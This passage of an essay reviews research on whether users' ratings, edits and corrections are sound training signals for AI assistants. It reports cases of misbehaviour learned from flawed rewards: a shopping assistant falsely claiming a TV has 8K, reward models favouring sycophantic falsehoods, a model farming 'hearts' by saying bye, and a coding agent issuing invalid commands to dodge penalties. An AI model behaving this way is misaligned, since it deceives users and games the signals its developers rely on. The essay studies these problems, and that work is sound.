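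A separate accuracy button would probably not fix this. To check that annotators were paying attention, the experiment included some answers that the same models had written to a different question. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the question. People seem to form a general impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge its details.

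*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers can tell which answers are right. The 301 participants read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers summarised these estimates as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which the readers could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

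Longer explanations raised readers' confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, but did not make readers better at telling them apart. In a second experiment, the score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement about a hundred words shorter, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The analysis moderately supported the conclusion that there was no real difference between the two.

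Most participants knew little about the subjects of the questions. On the multiple-choice questions, they could replace the model's answer with their own, and did so 18% of the time. Their replacements were right in 33% of cases, while the answers they rejected had been right in 39%. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied, so the models were wrong far more often than an assistant usually is. They also told participants in the trivia experiments not to look anything up. The results therefore describe what people can judge from reading an answer, which is how users give most thumbs-up ratings.

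### Medical and legal answers

Of the studies here, Shekar and colleagues' study of medical answers comes closest to measuring r and w. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a telemedicine site. Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these marks to sort the answers into high and low accuracy. Ninety-six people without medical training then each read ten answers, some by the model and some by the site's doctors, without knowing which was which.

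Participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' own answers. If we treat the two AI figures as r and w, a favourable judgement multiplies the odds that an AI answer is in the high-accuracy group by only about 1.09. An unfavourable judgement is more informative. Participants gave one to 5% of the high-accuracy answers and 13% of the low-accuracy ones, so it multiplies those odds by about 0.4. A team with data like these might reasonably discard the thumbs-up ratings and send the answers rated thumbs-down to an expert.

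Low-accuracy answers were not necessarily wrong, however. The study put an answer in that group if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so readers may have been right to see some merit in it. False approval of plainly wrong medical answers could well be below 87%. The study also had no separate category for hedged answers, although several of the model's replies hedged heavily. If w were 0.87, ratings would favour hedged answers only if their approval rate were above 87%.

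In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied how people use medical answers. They gave 404 participants eight yes-or-no questions. Most participants also saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web before answering.

People who saw the AI's unhedged replies gave the right final answer 88.5% of the time when the AI was right but only 33.0% of the time when it was wrong, which means they followed its wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. People without the AI got 77.9% and 64.7% right on the same two sets of questions. Everyone could search the web, but people with the AI used their own search for about 19% of their answers, compared with 93% for people without it. This fits the earlier point that many people could check an answer but few do. Someone who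 has just adopted a wrong answer seems unlikely to press thumbs-down, although following an answer is not the same as rating it.

The evidence on legal advice is thinner. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed people in the UK 18 short legal problems with advice from either ChatGPT or a lawyer, and asked how confident they would feel acting on it. When participants did not know the source, they rated their confidence at 7.23 out of 9 for ChatGPT's advice and 6.74 for the lawyers'. A second group's ratings were 7.08 and 6.82. The difference was small but held up in both groups, and it disappeared when participants knew the source.

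These scores compare advice by author, not by whether it was right, so they provide neither r nor w. In one of the problems, someone building a fence says the council has refused planning permission and insists on plain timber. ChatGPT recommended complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Both replies cite legislation and sound authoritative. A lay reader who saw only ChatGPT's reply would have no reason to suspect that it had missed the most useful point.

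### What a hedge costs

The remaining quantity, h, has received the least attention. No study described here compares how often users approve hedged answers with how often they approve confident right and wrong ones, but two show how people react to hedging.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, some participants used an AI that began half of its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The share of correct final answers still rose from 63.9% to 72.8%, mainly because people followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Yet these participants rated their intention to use the system again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedges. A developer who trained on that preference would remove the hedges, even though they improved accuracy.

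Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", left people's willingness to use the system at 3.36, no worse than with no hedges. But they improved accuracy less, to 67.9%, and that gain was not statistically significant. Since h depends partly on how a hedge is worded, a team should measure it for the phrases its own assistant uses. Training on ratings also risks selecting the hedges that people find easiest to ignore.

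Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were most confident in answers worded "I am sure", less confident in those worded "I am somewhat sure", and much less confident still in those worded "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so accurate hedges give readers useful information. The experiment did not test whether readers would give such hedges a thumbs-up. In the experiments on assertiveness, answers written to sound unsure received the lowest quality ratings of any style, though the many refusals among them may partly explain this.

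### Approval for agreeing with the user

So far the problem has been that people cannot see errors. They may also prefer some errors, particularly those that confirm what they already think. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied this in two ways. (Sycophancy here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is mistaken.)

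The researchers first took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, but even the strongest feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by only about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

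In the second study, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong, and one that agreed with the user and argued persuasively for the belief. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

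This test was demanding in some ways, because the false answers were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts and the raters could not look anything up. But it was easy in another way, because the mistaken belief was not the raters' own, so they had no pride at stake. Users may give a correction a lower rating when it contradicts something they have just said.

The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on human preferences like these, and it made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable falsehood above the explained correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above a bare "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me" 95% of the time. When used to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree with the user, it chose a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions.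 A perfect judge given the same answers would have chosen one for about 25%, so truthful answers were usually available.

A more recent study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to real user ratings. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The commenters had decided that the poster had. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

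Across the experiments, people rated replies that sided with them about 9–15% higher in quality. These replies also left them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they evidently did not notice that it was taking their side. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their ratings but did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

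Cheng and colleagues show that people's ratings of personal advice depend on whose side it takes. In the third experiment, the raters were the people involved in the conflict. These results do not measure w in the sense used above, because whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel is largely a question of value, and a vote among strangers is not an expert finding. The live conversations did not include even a vote.

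The same tendency could do more damage on questions that do have a right answer. Suppose a user asks whether a mistake on their tax return was their own fault, and it was. If users approve flattering wrong answers to such questions more often than unwelcome right ones, w is larger than r. A thumbs-up then lowers the probability that the answer was right, and training on the ratings would favour the wrong answer, even over a hedge that users liked only moderately. A team can check for this by splitting its sample according to whether the right answer was welcome.

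Hedging is also harder to measure in personal advice. Cheng and colleagues considered including a neutral reply but found that people often read neutrality as support. An assistant that says a quarrel has two sides may therefore get much of the approval it would get for taking the user's side.

### Which domains have evidence

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and even the study from 2026 used GPT-4o to produce its flattering replies. Their figures for how often models make mistakes are out of date, but their findings about people probably last longer, since readers have not become better at checking medical advice. However, w depends on the kind of error as well as on the reader. Improvements to models presumably remove the obvious mistakes first. The remaining mistakes would then be harder to see, and the false approval rate would go up. A team could check this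 conjecture by running the same test on two generations of its own model.

| Domain | Measured so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Short medical answers | Lay judgements of better and worse answers; how often people follow right and wrong ones | Approval of hedged answers; ratings from patients with the condition |
| Exam and trivia questions | How well readers tell right from wrong | Approval |
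| How-to answers, product descriptions, summaries of a supplied article | How many factual errors paid raters miss | Ratings from people who used the answer |
| Common misconceptions | Paid raters' choices between a correction and an agreeable falsehood | The choices of people who hold the belief |
| Legal advice | Lay preference between ChatGPT and lawyers | Any link to correctness |
| Personal advice | Ratings of flattering and critical replies, some from the people concerned | An independent standard of good advice |
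| Tax, contract drafting, code security, translation | Nothing in these studies | All three approval rates |

No row has all three approval rates from ordinary users of an assistant. The case for distrusting ratings is strongest for medical answers, where people in two experiments with different designs accepted most of the weak or wrong answers they saw. The case is nearly as strong for general factual questions, although the evidence comes from paid participants rather than users. For law, it is mostly presumption. Lay people like ChatGPT's advice, and it would be surprising if they could tell when it was wrong, but the experiments on legal advice did not test this.

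A team should assume a high false approval rate for tax, contracts and code security until it has its own figures, because users can't easily see whether those answers are correct. Tax is a good place to begin testing because an adviser can usually establish the right answer at a reasonable cost, and the questions are common enough to supply 200 wrong answers.

It is also an assumption that ratings are sound for search tasks. People can probably judge a shortened email, but they might well miss that a date was dropped. An editor can compare the two versions in a minute or two, so a team could run the whole test on edited emails first. That would also give the team a realistic value of w for a task where ratings should work well.

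## Tasks the user can check at once: using ratings and written corrections

A thumbs-up on a search task should be good evidence of quality. If the test on edited emails confirms that users rarely approve bad versions, a team can train on their ratings without paying experts. But few users rate anything, and a team can't tell from a thumbs-down whether an email was too long, too stiff or missing a date. The team can also learn from users' edits, the suggestions they accept or ignore, and their written complaints. These signals are more plentiful than ratings and often more precise.

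### Rating buttons

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback, most commonly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They then worked with eBay to test a prototype on 13 of its buyers and sellers. Participants mostly preferred thumbs to a five-star scale, and all noticed thumbs placed below the answer. Most also liked a short list of preset reasons, and many wanted a comment box. Reasons and comments suit training because "too long" and "left something out" can count against different qualities of an answer.

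Participants disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to the text they had just received or to the whole feature. Separate buttons for each part of a response might help, but the eBay staff who reviewed existing designs expected those to confuse people too. The products also prompted users for negative feedback more often than positive, so the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down partly reflects the interface.

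Users rarely click even a well-designed rating button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used Cider Chat, an assistant built into the company's programming software. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Single ratings also lack the comparison that a pair of answers provides. To test how much this matters, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad according to whether it had won. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on the pairs. But single ratings were easier to learn from in this test than in real use, because every question was equally likely to supply a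 good answer or a bad one. With real users, some questions draw low ratings whatever the quality of the answer, as when the visa applicant presses thumbs-down on bad news.

### The user's next message

Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the previous answer in developers' messages. It found them in about 8% of turns (7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Two people checked a sample, and the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time overall and 85% of the time for negative messages. The model at first tended to mistake pasted error logs for anger, so the researchers added a second prompt to remove the logs.

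Most messages express no feeling, so labelling them as positive or negative requires guessing. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary conversations, tells its labelling model to treat "Okay, next question" as neutral, but also lets the model change the label to positive or negative based on its own assessment of the answer. This puts an AI judge's opinion into data that is supposed to record the user's. Leaving these messages unlabelled would be safer.

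Messages that identify a fault are more useful. A user may rephrase the request, ask for missing information, say that the answer is wrong, or say how to fix it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

### How much a written correction is worth

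*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measures how much corrections help a model repair its answers. The researchers took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions, including programming, maths and logic problems, and had another model plant errors in them. It swapped cause and effect, deleted a crucial detail, replaced a name or number with a similar one, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a database command to delete inactive users lost its condition and would have deleted every user. Planting each of the four kinds of error in every answer gave 2,000 altered answers. Annotators checked 64 of them and agreed that 92% were wrong.

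The model that planted the errors also wrote short complaints in the style of a hurried user. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised each flawed answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the correct fix and judged whether each revision had made it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

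| Errors | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | AI judge chose the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 55% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 81% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(The paper is inconsistent about the small model's results on planted errors. Its text gives the figures above, but its tables give 49.2% and 80.8%.)

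Both models fixed more errors when the complaint was more specific. When it said only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, the small model fixed about 10 percentage points more errors than it did with no feedback. The gain over no feedback was about 17 points when the complaint pointed to the problem and about 32 when it gave the fix. For the large model, the gains were roughly 3, 6 and 9 points. In both models, a full correction produced about three times the gain of a complaint that said only that the answer was wrong.

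### Why an AI judge can miss the improvement

The last column of the table covers only cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the error and the other revision did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two without seeing the complaint, and it should have chosen the repaired answer every time. It did so in only 34% of cases for the large model's revisions of real answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that such comparisons have hidden the value of user feedback.

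Style seems to be part of the reason. Revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of changes to tone, length and formatting, which often sway AI judges. The judge can evidently detect the planted errors when the answers differ in little else, since it chose the original answer over the corrupted one at least 96% of the time.

However, the paper's measure of repair also relies on an AI judge. The researchers checked it against human annotations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a good 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations.

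This weakens the most striking result. The judge chose the large model's revision with feedback in 32.5% of all the real conversations, and in only 34% of those where supposedly only that revision had fixed the problem. Either the judge hardly noticed the repairs or many of them were never made, and the kappa of 0.24 makes it hard to tell which. The planted errors are better evidence that corrections help, but the judge's 55% comes from just 205 cases. If a few percent of the 2,000 answers were mislabelled, they could make up a good part of those 205.

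### Why an earlier study found feedback noisy

Earlier work by Liu and colleagues was less encouraging. They collected complaints from public conversation logs and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each question, one from the question alone and one that also used the older model's flawed answer and the complaint. On one set of logs, a reward model given only the question scored the answer written with feedback higher in 19% of cases. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%.

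The rise makes sense, because a reward model given only a request for a chart has no information that the user also wanted a label on the y-axis. But 48% is no better than a tie. The design may partly explain this, because the answer written with feedback started from a weaker model's draft, which may have lowered its quality, while the other answer was written from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started both revisions from the same draft. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they also removed complaints that reflected one user's wishes, which were just over half of the total.

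Liu and colleagues also trained small models on the new answers, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers. Training on answers written with feedback raised the score of one model, Vicuna-7B, from 6.09 to 6.86 on a test of 80 short questions. On a test with longer, more detailed requests, the same training lowered its score from 26.0 to 23.4, although training on answers written without feedback raised it to about 28. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed requests leave little to guess, so a model trained to anticipate complaints follows the requests less closely. GPT-4 marked both tests, so its bias may have affected the scores, but bias would not easily explain why one rose and the other fell.

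Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success by training on the follow-up messages directly. For each word of the original answer (strictly, each token), they compared how likely the model was to write it with and without sight of the user's next message:

score = log [P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation)]

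Training then makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The extra words get negative scores, but "YES" does not. If the user instead changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so training barely changes the model.

After training on about 14,000 conversations selected for containing feedback, Qwen3-8B followed the instructions in 85.0% of prompts on an automatically marked test, up from 83.9%. It also improved on the other main tests. When it was trained on a random sample of conversations instead, most of the gains were smaller, and its score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. These effects are modest, but they show that corrections can improve a model through training as well as help it revise a single answer.

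### Corrections for everyone and corrections for one user

Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained on that correction might start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers therefore had a language model decide whether addressing each complaint would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample.

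A team can apply the same test to each written correction. Corrections that identify a factual error or a missing step belong in general training, while the assistant can remember a preference for the user who expressed it. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that their method could learn one user's preferred style within about 50 exchanges, although a language model played the user. When many users share a preference, it is also evidence that the default should change. For example, if most people reply "make it shorter" after receiving a draft email, the drafts are too long.

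Some feedback should be left out of training, even when the user can judge the answer well. Liu and colleagues noticed that people often praised a model for going along with improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to go further. Praise therefore needs a safety check before it is used in training.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Programming tools supply far more feedback than chat does, because accepting or dismissing a suggestion is part of the work. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the next edit as the developer types, and the developer presses Tab to accept it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training on these choices, with over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward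 for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The developer of the tool chooses this figure directly, whereas the bluffing threshold for chat answers depends on how users happen to rate.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the reduction was in suggestions users didn't want.

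Acceptance can still be a poor target on its own. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. For a related feature that predicts edits, it uses acceptance to test new models but trains them with an AI grader. Some developers thought that feature made too many suggestions and others wanted more, so a rejection can reflect the developer's preferences.

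Edits to prose can serve the same purpose. When someone changes a draft email before sending it, the company has two versions for the same request and knows which one the user preferred. Pairs like this are used to train reward models. The company should ignore changes that add facts the assistant didn't have, such as a landlord's name.

### What silence means

The rule for ratings also applies to silence. If 1% of chat users rate a good answer and 3% rate a bad one, silence multiplies the odds that an answer was good by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, which is almost no evidence. But if developers accept 60% of good code suggestions and 10% of bad ones, ignoring a suggestion multiplies the odds that it was good by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. So it is reasonable to treat silence as missing data in chat and as a weak rejection in a code editor.

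Even when users can check a suggestion at once, how the system records their response matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system that records a rejection if the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. A developer who spends twelve seconds reading a long suggestion would count as having rejected it, so the rule may favour short suggestions.

Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, show what can happen when silence counts as zero in chat. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a message, which happened about 0.1% of the time, and labelled every other message 0. The quantity it predicts has two parts:

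P(heart) = P(user is pleased) × P(heart, given that the user is pleased)

Training an assistant on hearts can earn it more hearts while making it less helpful. Users often gave a heart to end a conversation, and assistant messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In a live test, the version trained hardest on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers thought it was useful mainly for tone and style. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness.

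Leaving cases out of the data can also distort training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent on signals such as whether its edits stay in the code. Cursor at first discarded cases in which the agent issued an invalid command. Failures normally brought a penalty and discarded cases didn't, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

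### What a developer can miss in one line of code

A short code suggestion is usually a search task for a professional developer, who can read it and see whether it fits. Suppose a developer is writing a function that emails password-reset links, and the editor suggests generating the random part of each link with the language's ordinary random-number generator instead of the one meant for security. The links look random, the emails arrive and the passwords reset. But an attacker who collects enough of the generator's output can predict later links and take over other people's accounts.

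A developer who doesn't know the difference between the two generators would accept either line, so both would score 0.75. If the insecure one is shorter or more familiar, people may accept it more often, and training would then favour it. The line's fit with the program is a search quality, but its security is a credence quality for this developer.

Working code often has hidden security faults. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), every model's code passed at least 73.6% of the functional tests, but no model passed both the functional and the security tests more than 25.1% of the time. At least 65% of each model's working solutions therefore failed on security. The benchmark's tasks are based on known vulnerabilities, so everyday code is presumably more secure.

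A team can keep using developers' acceptances to learn which suggestions fit, and run automated security tests on the accepted code before rewarding it. The penalty for failing a security test should be much larger than the 0.25 for a rejection, because an insecure suggestion may expose every account on the site, while an unwanted one wastes a second of the developer's time.

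## Tasks whose result comes later: asking for the rating after the outcome

Users can't judge a bread recipe until they have baked the loaf, whereas a developer can read a line of code before accepting it. A thumbs-up for the recipe at the end of the conversation is therefore a prediction of how the bread will turn out, based largely on the assistant's answer. If the answer says the bread will have a crisp crust in forty minutes, the user expects that. Training on these ratings rewards answers that raise expectations, whether or not the bread meets them.

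Asking for the rating after the user has seen the result, for example once the bread is baked, helps a good deal when the outcome is quick and clear. But people can misjudge even things they have used for months.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tested the remedy on shopping assistants. In one of their examples, a customer, played by another language model, wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the assistant can see the table of features. Option A has 8K for $1,860, Option C has it for $1,438, and Option B costs $1,010 but has no resolution listed. An assistant trained on ratings from the end of the conversation recommends B and says that it has 8K, and the customer buys it.

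Liang and colleagues score each purchase by its true utility. This is −1 if the product lacks the required feature and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise it is

price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

so Option C scores 1 and Option A about 0.77.

Before the television arrives, someone has to estimate this utility. The foresight value is the customer's own estimate after the conversation, and the hindsight value is the estimate of a simulator that has not read the conversation. In slightly simplified notation:

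foresight value = Σ b(s|z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s|w) × U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world (Option B has 8K, or it doesn't), z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, w is the simulator's information, and U is the resulting utility. In both lines, z affects U because it determines what the customer buys. In the first line, z also sets the probabilities, which is how a false claim raises the expected utility calculated there.

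Suppose the assistant's claim leaves the customer 95% sure that Option B has 8K. The foresight value of buying it is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the chance in the simulator is 10%, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The assistant could raise the foresight value by sounding more certain, but this wouldn't change the hindsight value.

In training, the assistant answers, a real or simulated customer decides what to buy, and the simulator generates the result. The rater sees the result before rating the conversation, and the rest of training proceeds as usual.

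The simulator must not generate the outcome from the assistant's own claims. If its prompt included the claim that Option B has 8K, it might describe a delighted customer admiring the picture, and the assistant would be rewarded for misleading both the customer and the simulator. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. They argue that the assistant then has no incentive to distort the simulator's assumptions, even if some are wrong. This seems right, but the assistant can still learn to exploit a fixed mistake. If the simulator overrates one brand of television, the assistant can get more reward by steering customers towards that brand.

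### Ratings before and after the result

Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants with 200 people recruited online, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Each participant had to find a product with a particular feature and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the product or return it, which gave the regret rate.

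| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people in each group, a gap of 0.05 between the first ratings could easily be due to chance. A company that compared the two assistants by their ratings at the end of the conversation would have found no clear difference. Yet, on average, customers of the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing.

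Higher immediate ratings also went with higher true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained assistant, but there was no significant relationship among those who used the other assistant. Training on a rating can apparently make it less informative, so a team that measured r and w (the approval rates for right and wrong answers) before training should measure them again afterwards.

### What the shopping study leaves open

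The assistants were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are now far behind the best models. Participants spent no money and did not choose which feature to look for. Liang and colleagues also tested restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, but only with simulated customers.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied all the feedback used in training. To check that feedback, the researchers asked 30 people to choose between two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 74%.

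The simulator did not have to be a large model. For one version of Llama-2-7B, true utility was −0.71 after training on immediate ratings, 0.18 after training with the large model as simulator, and 0.12 with the assistant's own starting model as simulator. But the outcome of a shopping task is simple to simulate, because the television either has 8K or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough when events unfold in several stages.

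One of their failures would occur with real outcomes too, because an outcome shows users how their choice turned out but seldom how the alternatives would have. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, A for $950 and B for $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant recommended A as the only suitable model. The customer would be satisfied with A and never learn that B met the same requirement for $180 less. People in the human study who bought nothing also didn't find out whether they had missed a suitable product.

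### Whether repeated use is enough

The experiment by Biermann and colleagues suggests that using an assistant every day does not make people good judges of it if no one shows them outcomes, although a later version of their paper makes a weaker claim.

In each of 16 rounds, participants saw a different image containing between 942 and 3,084 dots and had a minute to guess the number. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled up, but it sampled only near the edges, where dots were sparse, so its estimates were consistently too low. Participants received either an explanation of the algorithm's method, the true number after each round, both, or neither.

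The 2022 paper concluded that people could not verify the algorithm's quality, that explaining it made their decisions worse, and that revealing the right answer made them better. Only the last conclusion is unchanged in the revision, *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025). Averaged on a logarithmic scale, participants' final guesses were off by a factor of about 1.6 when they learned the true number, 2.5 when they had no help, and 3.5 when they had only an explanation. With both the explanation and the true number, the factor was 2.2, which was not significantly better than no help.

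The harm from explanations is less certain, because many people who were given an explanation typed zero or another absurdly low number. When the researchers removed guesses below 100, the harm shrank and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). They now conclude that the explanation did not help and may have hurt. Still, explanations can clearly do harm. Khanna, Wang and colleagues found in *AI Transparency Paradox* that explaining AI advice to medical students raised their diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong.

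The claim that algorithmic advice is a credence good has moved from the paper's title to an appendix, with a warning that it depends heavily on the task. The evidence is that people without help kept moving their guesses towards the algorithm's low estimate through all 16 rounds. But that estimate was closer to the truth than their average first guess in 14 rounds, so following it was often sensible. A few participants also noticed that it was too low.

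Revealing the answer may not have made people better judges of the algorithm either. The true number from one round gave them a useful starting point for the next, so they may just have become better at guessing the number of dots. A group that received both kinds of help provides more direct evidence. Its algorithm was accurate in every second round, and people followed it more closely in those rounds. People can therefore learn when to rely on advice if they see results and understand why the advice sometimes fails. The experiment did not ask anyone to rate the algorithm, so we have to infer that this applies to ratings, but the inference is fairly safe.

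### Developers who felt faster

Users who have finished a task may still not know whether the assistant helped. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task.

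The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had recorded these times themselves, but they had nothing to compare them with, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. So although whether the code worked was an experience quality for these developers, whether AI had saved them time was closer to a credence quality.

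The slowdown result is out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reports a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks from the experiment for that reason, and one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

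So developers who feel faster today may well be right, but the feeling is still weak evidence of how much faster they are. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier mistake.

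The person who feels faster may also be passing work on to someone else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI coding agents raised coding productivity, but that colleagues then took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, cites data on 22,000 developers showing that bugs and incidents grew several times faster than the individual gains. A thumbs-up from the developer who requested the code, even a month later, would not reflect most of these problems, so it would be useful to collect the reviewer's rating too.

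### Students who rated the wrong result

Students have months to judge a teacher, and they see some results along the way. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, examined how well students judge their teachers, using records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, and everyone in a course takes the same exams. Students must also take later courses that build on the first, so even those with a poor calculus teacher go on to more calculus and engineering.

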